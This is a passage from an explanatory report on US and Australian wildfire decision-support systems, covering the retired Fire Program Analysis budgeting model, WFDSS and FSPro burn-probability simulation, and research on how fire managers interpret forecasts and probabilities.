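Lueders and colleagues concluded that the agencies should not base budgets on the results until they had completed the module, which had already cost $16 million. The developers had released the software to more than 135 units without enough testing and had explained it in over 45 white papers whose content kept changing. The managers also asked readers to imagine an escaped fire being blamed on a budget cut based on an unfinished model.

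### From optimization to simulation

The science review recommended testing and improving the model, but the agencies replaced it. Leaders of a new science team told GAO that the model was fundamentally flawed and not worth refining. In 2006 the team offered senior officials five options, all of which involved the same basic changes to the modeling approach. Nobody documented a comparison of the old and new approaches.

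In the new system, local officials drew up the plans and software evaluated them. A unit might propose three sets of firefighting assets, for its current budget, 10 percent more, and 10 percent less, and pair each with three levels of fuel reduction, giving nine alternatives. The software simulated fire seasons, dispatching crews according to the unit's usual practice. For fires that escaped, it estimated the final size and cost using a model that simulated thousands of seasons.

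The agencies initially scored each alternative on five measures:

- the cost of suppressing fires
- acres burned near homes
- acres that met fire and fuel management objectives
- acres burned that contained highly valued resources, such as city watersheds
- the percentage of fires contained while small

Senior officials would decide how much each measure mattered and then compare national combinations of the units' alternatives.

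This dealt with the worst faults of the 2004 model, since plans were now tested against many seasons and more realistic dispatching. But it no longer searched for the best possible plan. Nine alternatives in each of 139 units can be combined in 9<sup>139</sup> ways, but all of them are combinations of plans that local officials chose to submit. If the best national plan would halve the engines in one unit and double them in another, and neither unit proposes such a change, the model cannot find that plan.

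GAO reached the same conclusion in 2008. It expected the system to produce only small changes to existing arrangements because the agencies were asking for alternatives close to current budgets. The system also held fixed about $200 million in centrally controlled assets, including large airtankers and many of the most qualified firefighters. Some field officials feared that colleagues would submit deliberately weak low-budget plans to make a larger budget look necessary.

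The Forest Service replied that a single most cost-effective solution was "conceptual; it is not based in reality". It argued that any reasonable plan is the best one under some assumptions about weather and values, and that a slight change in those assumptions can make another plan better. This is a good reason to distrust an optimum calculated for one median season, but a weaker defense of the narrow choice of alternatives, because the agencies could have used the same simulations to test much bolder plans. GAO said the new approach was unlikely to achieve what the agencies had promised, but did not say which approach was better.

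### Costs, delays and the end of the program

The agencies originally expected FPA to take about five years and cost more than $40 million. By 2008 the estimate was $43.9 million for development plus $9.7 million for staff, or about $54 million in total. Officials had told Congress they would begin using preliminary results in 2006. They repeated this in August of that year, well after they knew the system would change substantially. They then moved the target to spring 2009, when they were to prepare the fiscal year 2011 budget.

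The 2012 assessment was mostly favorable. Booz Allen Hamilton called FPA the best, and only, tool for coordinating fire spending nationally and reported that the agencies had used it to support their budget requests for fiscal year 2013. By then each unit had 12 alternatives, with budgets up to 20 percent above or below the current level. But the system still could not show where to spend money locally, and many local planners had lost trust in it because of the early software faults.

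Two years later, in September 2014, agency officials told GAO that FPA could not meet their requirements for preparing budgets or allocating resources, and that they would end it rather than keep adjusting it. The Denver Gazette's *Turf wars foil $50 million federal firefighting coordination program* quotes a blunter statement to GAO from that year, that the system "only delivered inconsistent and unacceptable results". *Fire Program Analysis (FPA)* (2015), a notice on the agencies' shared website, Forests and Rangelands, confirmed that the program had been retired.

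### Two explanations of the failure

Steve Botti, who once led the development team, blames the agencies' unwillingness to lose resources. He told The Denver Gazette that the early model had found vast inefficiencies, and that officials considered moving even 5 percent of resources from one place to another unacceptable. Douglas Rideout, a forest researcher at Colorado State University who also worked on FPA, says it was starting to produce results, and adds, "I think it scared people." Finney disagrees that infighting was the cause, and says the early system lacked good data, assumed perfect knowledge and gave nonsensical results, "the exact opposite" of how an organization would respond to more money.

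None of the three is a neutral source. Botti ran the project, and Rideout co-wrote the paper on its weighting system. Finney helped write the science review and later served on the science team for the project's replacement.

The review documents support Finney's criticisms of the 2004 model. They describe its assumption of perfect knowledge, its use of a single season, and how escapes could rise with the budget, and they were written years before anyone was arguing about why the program had ended. The scientists are also unlikely to have invented these faults to protect particular budgets, because they reported in January 2006, before headquarters had analyzed the units' final submissions to see who would gain and lose nationally.

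But the same documents contain evidence for Botti's view. Lueders and colleagues wrote that most fire managers thought their resources were barely sufficient and would be reluctant to give them up on the advice of a model they did not trust. They also found no shared belief within the agencies that change was needed. So the managers' distrust of the model and their fear of losing crews reinforced each other, and it is hard to say how much resistance a better model would have met.

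Botti's claim that the early modeling suggested moving billions of dollars' worth of firefighting resources fits the record poorly. According to the science review, the units submitted plans costing within 5 percent of their baseline, and federal spending on preparing for and fighting wildfires was then about $3 billion a year. A national plan built from those submissions could not have moved billions in one year's budget. Botti may have had other model runs in mind, or the value of resources over many years.

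Finney's explanation accounts for the end of the 2004 model better than the end of the program. The replacement no longer relied on one season or perfect dispatching, but the agencies still abandoned it. The science team's leaders had told GAO that plans from the field would be easier to implement, and the replacement's design made large transfers between units unlikely. This design made the system less threatening to local managers, but also much less useful for the reallocation that had justified building it.

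The faults of the 2004 model were reason enough not to base a budget on its results, but they do not show that its recommendations to move resources were wrong. To find out, the agencies would have had to run the recommended plans and the existing arrangements through the same large set of simulated seasons. The science reviewers had proposed this kind of test, but the agencies replaced the model without improving it or testing it further.

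### The successors

After FPA ended, the agencies still distributed money for firefighting preparedness and fuel reduction mainly according to historical amounts, GAO found in 2015. Until new systems were ready, the agencies relied on moving resources around as situations arose, according to GAO's *Dry Hot American Summer*. Dispatchers and regional coordinators therefore had to correct any mismatch the budget had left once the fire season was under way.

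Rideout and Finney each helped build a successor. Rideout's STARFire, made for the National Park Service, compared fuel reduction projects by their return on investment and showed how to divide a budget between fuel reduction and preparedness. The Park Service used it to analyze about 50 parks but stopped funding it in 2020, with about 350 still to do. Officials told The Denver Gazette that collecting data nationwide would have taken much longer, and that smaller projects would help decisions sooner. They had no replacement planned.

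The agencies intended to replace FPA with Finney's Wildland Fire Investment Planning System and expected a preliminary version in 2015. The system can compare spending on preparedness, large-fire suppression and fuel reduction, and Finney says it shows that the government should invest at least ten times more in dealing with overgrown forests. In late 2020 its developers were still trying to collect data on state and local firefighting resources, which Congress had asked the agencies in 2001 to take into account. No federal agency was basing its budget on the system at that point, and it is unclear whether any has done so since.

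## The US Wildland Fire Decision Support System

The Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) is for officials who already have a fire burning, whereas Fire Program Analysis dealt with budgets years before any particular fire. WFDSS is a website where an agency administrator and staff map the fire, assess what it threatens, choose a course of action and publish the decision as an official record. The site runs models that predict how the fire will spread and recommends what level of management team it needs. The officials write the course of action themselves, and the site does not search for the best one.

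An earlier tool came closer to optimization. Fillmore and Paveglio (2023), in *Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) for full suppression*, describe the Escaped Fire Situation Analysis, which the Forest Service developed after revising its fire policy in 1978. Managers compared several strategies and preferred the one with the lowest expected total of firefighting costs and net damage, much like the expected-loss calculation for fires A and B. But researchers found that the results depended heavily on the judgment of whoever completed it. A successor in the 1990s gave managers more freedom to choose among suppression strategies. They used separate systems for fires they let burn for ecological reasons. In 2005 an interagency board ordered a single web-based replacement for all these systems, and WFDSS was in full use by September 2009.

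### From a new fire to an approved decision

A federal fire needs a published decision if it escapes initial attack, or if managers want it to do some ecological good while they protect homes or other property from it. A fire still under initial attack does not need one, but Wildland Fire Management RD&A, the program office that runs WFDSS, encourages officials to start a decision then so that they are further along if the fire escapes.

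Staff first set a planning area around the land the fire might affect, and the software lists the known buildings, infrastructure and habitats inside it, along with the objectives that existing land plans set for that area. A cabin just outside the boundary will be missing from the list and from the risk ratings based on it. The decision must include at least one objective. *Exploring Adoption Success of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System* (Noble, 2019) gives the example of allowing fire to play its natural role in a wilderness area.

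Staff then rate how important the things under threat are, how likely the fire is to reach them and how much harm would follow. An organization assessment combines this rating with the difficulty of the operation and outside pressures such as media interest to produce the system's clearest prescriptive output, a recommended level of management team.

The next step is the course of action, which must contain at least one specific action for meeting the objectives. In the wilderness example, crews might use trails and natural barriers to keep the fire inside the wilderness. Staff estimate the final cost, and the administrator writes a rationale for the choice. Once the responsible administrators approve the decision, the software turns it into a permanent document. The administrator passes the document's direction to the incident commander in a letter delegating authority. Each later reassessment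 produces a new document.

### How FSPro estimates where a fire may spread

Weather forecasts are reliable for only three to five days, but a large fire can burn for weeks, so FSPro (Fire Spread Probability) simulates the fire under hundreds or thousands of possible weather sequences. Mark Finney and colleagues at the Forest Service developed the method. *A Method for Ensemble Wildland Fire Simulation* (Finney, Grenfell and colleagues, 2010) explains the steps.

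An analyst supplies the fire's current outline, a map of vegetation and terrain, and typically 10 to 20 years of records from a nearby weather station. The program first generates a dryness value for each day, using a fire-danger index that rises as vegetation dries. If f(t) is the seasonal average of the index on day t, and a(t) is a random daily disturbance, the simulated index is

z(t) = f(t) + φ<sub>1</sub>a(t−1) + φ<sub>2</sub>a(t−2) + … + a(t).

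The weights φ carry part of each earlier disturbance forward because large logs dry out and absorb moisture slowly. Simulated dry days therefore tend to come in runs, as real ones do. The program treats wind more simply, drawing each day's speed and direction at random from the station's records for that time of year, regardless of the previous day's wind. For the first few days, it can use the forecast instead.

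The program then simulates a separate fire for each weather sequence by finding the flames' quickest route to each point on the map. Dryness determines how long the fire spreads each day. In the paper's example settings, it spreads for six hours on the driest days and two hours on days only somewhat drier than usual.

Finally, the program counts how often each map cell burns. If the fire reaches a cell in B of N simulations, the cell's burn probability is B/N. The map shows these probabilities as colored bands, such as 20 to 40 percent.

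Suppose an analyst runs only ten simulations of a fire with a campground to its north, a ranch to its east and a town beyond the ranch.

| Simulated weather | Number of simulations | Places that burn |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate west wind | 3 | Ranch |
| Strong west wind | 2 | Ranch and town |
| South wind | 4 | Campground |
| Rain | 1 | None |

The ranch burns in five of the ten simulations, the campground in four and the town in two, so their burn probabilities are 50, 40 and 20 percent. On a map with bands 20 points wide, the ranch and the campground are both in the 40 to 60 percent band. A commander who mistakes the edge of that band for a forecast of the fire's perimeter would expect both places to burn, but the fire never burns both in the same simulation. In nine of the ten, it burns exactly one of them, which the map doesn't show either.

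Finney and colleagues warn against several misreadings of the probability contours. Each point on an 80 percent contour has an 80 percent chance of burning by the end of the simulated period. The contour does not mean that 80 percent of the fire will be inside it, or that the fire has an 80 percent chance of growing to that size. The bands also do not show when the fire will reach a place or from which direction.

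Burn probabilities work well for estimating average losses. If the ranch has 2 buildings, the campground 10 and the town 50, the expected loss is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 15 buildings. The sum is valid even though the three places never all burn in the same simulation.

Estimating small burn probabilities requires many simulations. Some analysts working on real fires used 600, and others about 5,000. A place with a true burn probability of 1 percent would burn in about six of 600 simulations, but chance could easily make it three or nine. Finney and colleagues concluded that repeatable estimates require many thousands of simulations, and even more for the rarest events.

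FSPro also does not account for firefighting. A 60 percent chance that the fire reaches a road means a 60 percent chance if nobody fights it. NWCG's *FSPro*, a training page from the group that sets shared wildfire standards, warns that people can easily misinterpret the results. Two of its three sample sentences for reporting them begin, "If no management actions are taken", and the third adds that crews are already working to slow the fire.

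Finney and colleagues compared the model's results with 91 real fires from 2007 to 2009. The real fires were usually smaller than the average simulated fire. For the Station Fire in California, the simulated average was about 75,000 hectares and the actual size about 55,000. But real fires also reached low-probability areas more often than the model predicted, frequently in narrow fingers, so commanders should not treat those areas as safe. Firefighting may explain some of both errors, because crews put out the sides and rear of a fire but sometimes burn vegetation ahead of it, which moves its edge outward. The comparison left out fires that ended before the simulated period did, so it does not show how the model performs on fires that crews or rain stop early.

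### What managers use the system for

For a study published with Paveglio in the *Journal of Forestry* in 2020, Noble interviewed 42 Forest Service employees who used WFDSS in the Pacific Northwest or had taken an advanced class in its fire models. To get a range of views, the researchers drew names at random within each type of user account, from dispatchers to fire behavior specialists. They contacted 106 people, and the interviews averaged 45 minutes.

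Managers said they used the system mainly to justify actions they had already taken and, as one put it, to "just basically document the decision we've already come to". They usually settled on a plan by talking to each other, and using WFDSS rarely changed it much. On fast-moving fires, they often had to arrange evacuations or brief an incoming team before they could complete the decision in the system. Experienced managers also trusted their own sense of what a fire would do, much like the fireground officers Klein and colleagues interviewed.

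The published decision did not always match what crews did. Sometimes the administrator left it out of the briefing for the incoming team, and sometimes the team disregarded it. A shift in the wind or pressure from elected officials could also change the plan before anyone updated the document.

Fillmore and Paveglio then interviewed 46 Forest Service users in the Southwest, mostly by phone or video, between February and July 2020. They sampled within account types and had a response rate of about 42 percent among the eligible people they contacted. A small group that included the administrator, fire staff, natural resource specialists and the incident commander usually made decisions. One or two skilled operators, known as "drivers", entered the data and ran the software for everyone else. Interviewees often knew the drivers by name and worried that there were fewer of them each year. One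 said their forest had "maybe" two people who were very good at it.

Groups worked this way both on fires they were trying to put out and on fires they were managing for ecological benefit, but they found the system more useful for managed fires. Those fires left time to plan control lines, discuss smoke with nearby towns and protect ranchers' fences. Suppression decisions were simpler and more urgent. One incident commander used WFDSS on managed fires but had never used it for suppression. The greater usefulness for managed fires is a little surprising, since the system has no tools designed specifically for them.

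Some experienced managers admitted "gaming" the ratings until the output matched their own judgment. They were most likely to depart from the recommended management team when the fire was on the border between two levels. Others worried that an investigator could trace a bad outcome back to an override. That fear could make administrators follow a recommendation for a larger team even when they think the local staff could manage the fire.

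Both studies rely on what people remembered and chose to say, and neither measured how often WFDSS changed a decision. They cover one agency in two regions and share an author, so they are not fully independent. However, the program that runs WFDSS paid for Noble's study, and Fillmore works for the Forest Service, so neither had an obvious reason to understate the system's influence.

### Whether documentation is a failure

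Fillmore and Paveglio report that, according to a 2016 program document, WFDSS was meant to provide optimal decisions that incident commanders could implement directly. The role described in the interviews was much more modest. The software was also poorly suited to that aim, because finding an optimal decision requires a way to compare possible plans against an objective, and WFDSS leaves officials to devise and choose the plan. Most published decisions set broad direction and leave the tactics open, so a commander could not simply carry them out.

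But documentation was part of the design from the start. The Northern Rockies Fire Science Network lists making decisions easier to document among the system's original goals, and the National Interagency Fire Center's rulebook requires a process that will "guide and document" them. The interviews therefore suggest that WFDSS documents decisions much better than it guides them.

A good record written beforehand lets investigators judge a decision by what the administrator knew at the time, not by how the fire turned out. It also gives incoming teams, neighboring agencies and specialists such as archaeologists one place to find the fire's perimeter and the plan. Some managers told Noble that filling in the document had reminded them of a threatened site they had forgotten, which could change their strategy, so the process can help even a group that has already made up its mind.

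The same record is much less useful if officials write it after acting, when they may know how the fire turned out and have a reason to present their choice favorably. Investigators also can't learn much from risk ratings that staff adjusted to support a decision already made. The program office reviewed published decisions in 2014 and found most objectives so general that "they could apply to any fire in the country". Such objectives give commanders little guidance and investigators little explanation.

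Documentation also takes time from people who have other urgent work. One administrator told Fillmore and Paveglio that publishing a decision should take no more than two hours. If five people spend two hours on each decision and the process changes one decision in 20, the agencies spend 200 staff hours for every change. That is worthwhile if the change saves a neighborhood, but probably not if it only adjusts a boundary on a map. Nobody knows how often the process changes a decision, but researchers could estimate this by asking administrators to write down their intended plan before they open WFDSS, then comparing it with the decision they publish.

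The document is more useful if officials publish it before delegating authority, because the commander can then use it and the group can still correct a mistake. A document published afterward mainly serves investigators, and is less useful to them than an earlier one would be. Some managers in the Southwest publish a brief decision first and refine it later, which seems a sensible compromise for a fast-moving fire.

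Requiring officials to document their decisions does not ensure that they use the analysis, as the 2016 Chimney Tops 2 fire in Tennessee shows. According to Noble, an Interior Department report found that decision support tools had played a limited role in managing the fire's risks and attributed this to technical and cultural barriers.

### The new version

On March 26, 2025, the agencies replaced the original software with a redesigned version, at first called WFDSS NextGen, but the underlying process is largely the same. Wildland Fire Management RD&A's *WFDSS Next Gen Released March 2025* describes a more map-based system that draws on user feedback since 2007. The system automatically lists what is at risk in the planning area and includes map layers from Risk Management Assistance, a separate program for large fires. Among the spread models, the developers prioritized FSPro because it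 had no desktop alternative.

The first release made approval harder in places. Only one person could approve a decision, and the software did not notify that person when the decision was ready. Officials in Alaska, where several agencies might need to agree, emailed drafts to each other and pasted images of the approvals into the final document. An update in September 2025 allowed multiple approvers and added automatic checks for missing sections.

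The WFDSS (2025) team then failed to get funding for further development and lost 80 percent of its development staff for fiscal year 2026. The team said it would maintain the software and improve existing features where possible, but add no new ones. WFDSS's *Releases*, the log of later updates, nevertheless lists some substantial changes. Officials must now complete sections on firefighter safety and on weather and smoke, and the software alerts them when a decision is due for reassessment. They can also classify their strategy as "direct extinguishment", attacking the burning edge, or "indirect confinement", working away from it, to match the terms federal agencies adopted in 2026.

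WFDSS (2026) provides a paper form for use during outages. Staff must promptly copy the form into the system afterward and note that they did so. A group using the form can still record its decision, but it doesn't have the online models or the automatic list of threatened places.

Both interview studies predate the redesign. The automatic list should save some of the time managers complained about, but the new required sections add work. The drivers also had to learn a new interface, and the agencies will still depend on them unless more staff learn to run the software.

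## How fire managers read forecasts and probabilities

A burn-probability map can improve a decision only if the people managing the fire understand and believe it. *Wildfire decision support tools* (Rapp, 2020) draws on interviews with 27 US fire and weather professionals to explain why this is difficult. Fire models may give unreliable results, and managers may not use the results they get. Technical specialists on incident management teams try to overcome both problems. Managers use the models, including for tactical planning, but the models do not determine their decisions.

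According to the project's final report, *Fire modeling and social science analysis of fire managers' use of fire weather data* (Toman, Wilson and colleagues, 2021), the interviews took place between March and May 2017 with 27 participants from four federal land agencies, state agencies and the National Weather Service. Fifteen were technical specialists in planning, five worked in operations and only two worked in command. The interviews are therefore much better evidence of how specialists see commanders than of the reverse.

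### What specialists do with a model

In a fire's first hours, crews mostly follow preset guidelines, and a weather forecast is more useful to them than a model of fire spread. WFDSS results often arrive too late at this stage and may depend on vegetation maps that are several years old.

Later in a fire, the specialists had more confidence in the models than the managers did. One said that even a 50 percent accurate model "gets you in the ballpark". A manager expected any spread model to overpredict, which fits the finding by Finney and colleagues that real fires were usually smaller than the simulated average. Managers described the output as a story about what might happen, or as a "gut check" on their expectations.

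Specialists translate between the model and the team in several ways. One is to adjust the model's inputs until its results match the fire, and some have deliberately made an input less accurate to get a better forecast. Suppose a model predicts that a fire will run four miles in an afternoon, but crews see it run only two. The analyst might enter damper vegetation than the records show, so that the model also predicts two miles, and keep that setting for the next day. This takes a good understanding of the model, because the adjustment can hide the real cause of the error. If the fire was slow because a ridge sheltered it from the wind, the adjusted forecast will be too low once the fire crosses the ridge.

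The specialists also collect observations from crews, check them and include them in the forecast where the crews will recognize them. One specialist said nothing did more for "street cred with the ground pounders". Another said crews would change their tactics after hearing a plain explanation of why the wind would gust to 40 miles an hour and getting answers to their questions. Several preferred to be at the fire in person and to work with the same operations chief from one fire to the next, because trust took time to build.

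Even with trust, managers questioned forecasts that differed from their own. One specialist said, "If we tell them something that they already have concluded, they love it." An operations chief said that anyone without a good idea of what the next 48 hours would bring was "not a very good ops chief". For people who think this way, relying on a model means admitting incompetence. They are therefore most likely to reject a forecast when it contradicts them, which is also when it could help them most.

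### Choosing a strategy when the odds are known

Researchers have used choice experiments to measure how much weight managers give to a probability, which interviews can't show. In these experiments, people choose repeatedly between invented options, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate what influenced their choices.

For *Risk Preferences in Strategic Wildfire Decision Making* (2013), Wibbenmeyer, Hand and colleagues emailed a survey to 2,054 federal fire managers, starting in March 2009, and received 583 completed responses. Each manager saw three fires on maps with 25 and 75 percent burn-probability contours, much like those in WFDSS. Either 5 or 30 homes were at risk, along with a valued watershed. For each fire, the managers chose among three strategies four times. The strategies differed in what they protected, their chance of success (50, 75 or 90 percent), their cost,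 how long the fire would last and how many hours crews and aircraft would be exposed to danger.

When the chance of the fire arriving rose from 25 to 75 percent, managers' aversion to leaving homes unprotected rose by only about 37 percent. It would have tripled if they had been minimizing expected losses. With 30 homes at risk instead of 5, their aversion rose by about 28 percent, when it should have risen sixfold. Responses this weak would lead managers to overprotect against small threats relative to large ones.

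Economists call part of this pattern probability weighting, which means acting as if a stated probability were higher or lower than it is. The researchers described it with the formula

π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)<sup>γ</sup>),

where p is the stated probability, π(p) is the weight a person gives it, and γ measures the distortion. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

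The estimated γ for the chance of the fire reaching homes was about 0.20. At that value, a manager treats 25 percent as about 34 percent and 75 percent as about 46 percent, so two very different contours have nearly the same effect. For a strategy's chance of saving homes, γ was about 1.43, which distorts probabilities the other way. Managers treated a 75 percent chance of success as about 85 percent, and so saw relatively little difference between 75 and 90 percent. One explanation is that managers pay more attention to what they can control. The strategies differed in their chance of success, but the fire was equally likely to reach the homes whichever one managers chose.

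A second experiment, from 2012, tested probabilities closer to certainty. *Identifying risk preferences among wildfire managers and the consequences for incident management* (Hand, Calkin and Thompson, 2014) analyzed choices by 1,027 federal managers, most of whom chose eight times between a safe strategy and a risky one. The safe strategy used a moderate number of crews and aircraft. The risky strategy was to monitor the fire with very few, which would usually be cheap but could end very badly. The chance of a good outcome ranged from 70 to 99.5 percent, and managers saw it as a percentage and as a number of fires out of 1,000.

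The analysis sorted managers into two groups, one with moderate probability weighting (γ of about 0.7) and one with severe weighting (γ below 0.2). This difference can reverse a decision. In one version of the choice, the safe strategy cost $300,000 if things went well and $500,000 if they went badly, while the risky strategy cost $25,000 or $2 million. The table shows the average costs when the chance of a bad outcome is 5 percent, ignoring property damage, danger to aircrews and any general dislike of risk.

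| Manager | Weight on the bad outcome | Safe strategy | Risky strategy | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 5% | $310,000 | $124,000 | Risky |
| Moderate weighting (γ = 0.703) | 12% | $323,000 | $255,000 | Risky |
| Severe weighting (γ = 0.165) | 46% | $392,000 | $930,000 | Safe |

The manager with severe weighting chooses the safe strategy, which costs two and a half times as much on average. That strategy can also be more dangerous because it can require more flying. When the chance of a good outcome is 99.5 percent, the safe strategy requires about 50 hours of flying on average, but the risky one can require as few as 11.

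Hand and colleagues estimated the effects of such choices across many fires. If managers minimized expected losses, there would be 2.6 aviation deaths per 1,000 fires. The choices in the statistical model would lead to 3.6 to 4.1 deaths, depending on the managers' education, and would raise the average cost of fighting a fire from $339,000 to around $600,000 or more. By the model's estimates, managers with a bachelor's degree had about a 66 percent chance of belonging to the moderate group, compared with about 25 percent for those who had not gone beyond high school. Education may not be the cause, since people with degrees may have had different careers.

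Both experiments used invented fires and measured error against expected loss, which is not the only reasonable objective. Wibbenmeyer and colleagues also asked managers for the strategy that best met community, leadership and political expectations, so the answers may partly reflect the pressure managers feel. Some managers may also have doubted the stated probabilities. A manager who has seen several "90 percent" plans fail is right to assume the real chance is lower. In one odd result, managers preferred a 50 percent chance of saving the watershed to a 75 percent chance.

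The distortion also differed between the two probabilities in the first experiment, so designers cannot apply a single correction to every number on the screen.

### How an earlier decision affects the use of a forecast

Commanders usually read a forecast after someone has already chosen a tactic. *Assessing the role of short-term weather forecasts in fire manager tactical decision-making* (Rapp, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) studied the point 48 hours into a fire when a new team takes over. Of the 669 Forest Service fire management officers contacted, 182 completed the experiment. These officers had worked in fire for an average of 24 years.

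The managers all read about the same fire. The researchers then told 103 of them, chosen at random, that the first team had attacked it indirectly, by building control lines away from its edge, and told the other 79 that the team had attacked directly, at the edge. Each manager saw nine sets of three possible conditions, and each set came with a map of likely fire spread. For each set, the manager chose the condition that most justified changing tactics, or chose to keep the existing tactic in all three.

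The table shows how much each piece of information influenced the choice. The scores in each column add up to 100, apart from rounding.

| Information | Switching from indirect to direct attack | Switching from direct to indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the fire season | 37 | 23 |
| Wind forecast | 19 | 12 |
| Rain forecast | 19 | 31 |
| Fire-danger index | 16 | 22 |
| Humidity forecast | 8 | 11 |

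Rain was the most important factor for managers who had inherited a direct attack, but for those who had inherited an indirect one, it mattered half as much as the time of year. This difference could be rational, because the two groups were considering different moves. A manager may reasonably want light winds before sending crews to the fire's edge but worry more about a lack of rain when crews are already there.

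The clearest sign that the earlier decision mattered is that, in some conditions, managers would keep whichever tactic the first team had chosen. For example, the estimates imply that the average manager would continue either a direct or an indirect attack on a humid, slightly windy day in the middle of the season, with rain likely and fire danger falling. Rapp and colleagues point out that this can be sensible when changing tactics is costly and the benefit is unclear.

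Most of the difference between the groups arose because managers liked indirect attack. Before learning what the first team had done, 68 percent preferred indirect attack. Managers kept an indirect attack in 48 percent of the choice sets but a direct attack in only 8 percent.

The managers had less confidence in wind and rain forecasts than in humidity forecasts, although wind and rain influenced them more. Their doubts about wind were justified. Toman and colleagues cite a study showing that the national forecasts consistently underpredicted wind speeds above about nine miles an hour, and that fire-spread models are very sensitive to this error.

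Rapp and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that software could prompt managers to consider whether they would read the forecast differently if the first team had chosen the opposite tactic. They also warn that managers may not make the trade-offs that optimization models are built on. A manager might use a rule such as "attack directly if rain is coming, otherwise look at the wind", or refuse to accept any extra risk to one town whatever the benefit elsewhere. Software that adds up the advantages of each plan will then recommend trade-offs that the manager has ruled out.

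### What Australian analysts show and hold back

Australian fire agencies have trained many more fire behavior analysts over the past two decades and given them software that simulates how bushfires spread. The anthropologist Timothy Neale has studied these analysts and their tools since *Burning anticipation* (2016), which examined a government pilot program in Victoria that used simulation to plan how to reduce fire risk.

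Analysts have sometimes given commanders several forecasts for the same fire. Neale and May (2018) describe a planning unit for Victoria's Great Divide fires that issued a "possible worst case", a "probable worst case" and an "average worst case". These labels rank the forecasts but don't give their probabilities. One commander might take "probable worst case" to mean a one in three chance and another one in twenty, and the two would prepare very differently.

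Analysts can also withhold a forecast. Neale, Vergani and colleagues (2021), in *'Any prediction is better than none'?*, asked about this in a survey of incident controllers, planning officers and others in similar roles. They invited 616 people in October 2020 and got 208 valid responses. In one scenario, an analyst with uncertain information about where a fire started and where it is now refuses to give any prediction until reliable reports arrive. Sixty-one percent said this was not appropriate. Some wanted a "quick and dirty" prediction that the analyst could correct later, and others wanted a worst case or several scenarios. A few of those who supported the analyst said that an initial prediction is hard to forget even when it turns out to be wrong.

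The disagreement matters because a rough map an hour after ignition may start a necessary evacuation, but it may also send crews to the wrong side of the fire and make the commander slow to reconsider where the danger is. The survey measured what users wanted, but not how often analysts withhold predictions or what happens when they do.

Users with more than 20 years of experience were more willing than the rest to share a map of a possible threat to a town with the public, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale against 3.25. Neale and colleagues had expected senior and experienced users to be more cautious about sharing predictions. Agencies in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had already published spread predictions on social media, for the first time, during the 2019–20 fire season.

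The researchers had also expected most users to trust a local fire manager over a distant analyst. When the two disagreed about which of two fires was more dangerous, users gave 51 percent of their crews to the fire the analyst considered more dangerous and 49 percent to the one the local manager did. Some said they were hedging until they knew more, and others said it depended on the person. One had "a small crew of trusted FBANs I would back 100%" (FBAN is the Australian abbreviation for these analysts). People who consulted analysts more often also rated their work as clearer and more accurate. Familiarity may have built this trust, or people who already trusted analysts may have consulted them more.

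Clarke, Symon and colleagues (2026) write in *What makes a good fire simulator* that many questions remain about how commanders use fire simulators, despite the tools' widespread use.

### Comparing ways to show uncertainty

The example in the section on WFDSS, a fire with a ranch, a campground and a town nearby, shows why the format matters. South wind was the most common weather in the ten simulations, so a single line based on it would show the campground burning and the ranch untouched, even though the ranch burned in more of the simulations than the campground did. Probability bands would show that both places were at risk, but not which places burn together. A set of scenarios would show this, but the commander would also need to know how likely each one was. An analyst could explain all of this aloud if the commander had time.

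| Format | What a commander may miss | Evidence from fire managers |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | Places that burn in other weather | Opinion: many Australian users wanted an early prediction, even a rough one |
| Probability bands | Differences between bands, and which places burn together | Test: Wibbenmeyer and colleagues found weak responses to the 25 and 75 percent contours |
| Scenarios | How likely each one is | Opinion: a few Australian users asked for several scenarios or a worst case |
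| Specialist's spoken judgment | Mistakes the specialist and commander share | Opinion: interviews, mostly with specialists |

Only the claim about bands is based on an experiment, and it did not compare bands with any other format. Managers might respond just as weakly to scenarios with the same probabilities attached. Managers in the 2012 experiment saw probabilities as both percentages and frequencies, such as 950 fires out of 1,000, and many still distorted them severely, so showing frequencies is not a complete solution either.

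In an earlier experiment that Rapp and colleagues cite, fire managers took more risks when the researchers described outcomes as losses to minimize than when they described the same outcomes as gains. If 100 homes are at risk, a specialist who says a plan "will probably save 80" may therefore get a different decision from one who says it "will probably lose 20". This is a particular weakness of spoken advice, because people may not notice the choice of words or write it down.

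The 2012 experiment also varied how it presented the danger to aircrews. Half the managers saw hours of flying, and the other half saw expected deaths per 1,000 fires. Hand, Wibbenmeyer and colleagues (2015), in *Risk preferences, probability weighting, and strategy tradeoffs in wildfire management*, report that managers who saw fatality risk tended to make choices with fewer aviation deaths but distorted probabilities more. In the 2014 analysis, the managers' choices led to between 3.1 and 3.3 deaths per 1,000 fires when they saw deaths, compared with 3.6 to 4.1 when they saw hours. Expected property damage and firefighting costs were also lower. Replacing flying hours with a more meaningful number therefore seems to have helped overall, despite the greater distortion, without giving managers more to read.

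### When more information does not help

Better information improves a decision only if it could change the choice. As with fires A and B, a commander may not need a precise forecast to see which plan is better.

The evidence that managers often leave information unused is fairly strong, and includes the US interviews, the studies of WFDSS and the weak responses to burn probabilities. There is much less evidence that extra information makes fire decisions worse, because few researchers have measured decision quality. Rapp, Courtney and Franz, in a later review also called *Wildfire decision support tools*, conclude that future research should focus more explicitly on whether the tools are effective. They found that people also use the tools for purposes other than making decisions, such as confirming what they already know.

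Accurate warnings can become less useful when they are repeated often. Some of the people Toman and colleagues interviewed described "red flag fatigue", in which crews stop paying attention to official warnings of dangerous fire weather. In one area the warnings lasted for much of the summer. First-year firefighters could come to treat extreme conditions as normal. If a warning is in force on 80 days out of 100, crews can't use it to identify the five worst. Some interviewees suggested adding levels such as "super red" for the worst days.

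## Risk maps and structured discussion on large US wildfires

Even with a good forecast of where a fire will spread, a management team must still decide where to stop it. Since 2017 the US Forest Service has helped teams make that decision through a program called Risk Management Assistance. The program grew out of Life First, a 2016 commitment by the agency's leaders to stop exposing firefighters to unnecessary danger. *A Qualitative Study on the US Forest Service's Risk Management Assistance Efforts* (Schultz, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes the program's early years. In 2017 and 2018 the agency sent teams that included experienced administrators and analysts to large fires, and it then switched to remote support. The program assisted on 11 fires in 2017 and 66 in 2020. Most users now get its maps from a free public website, the Risk Management Assistance dashboard.

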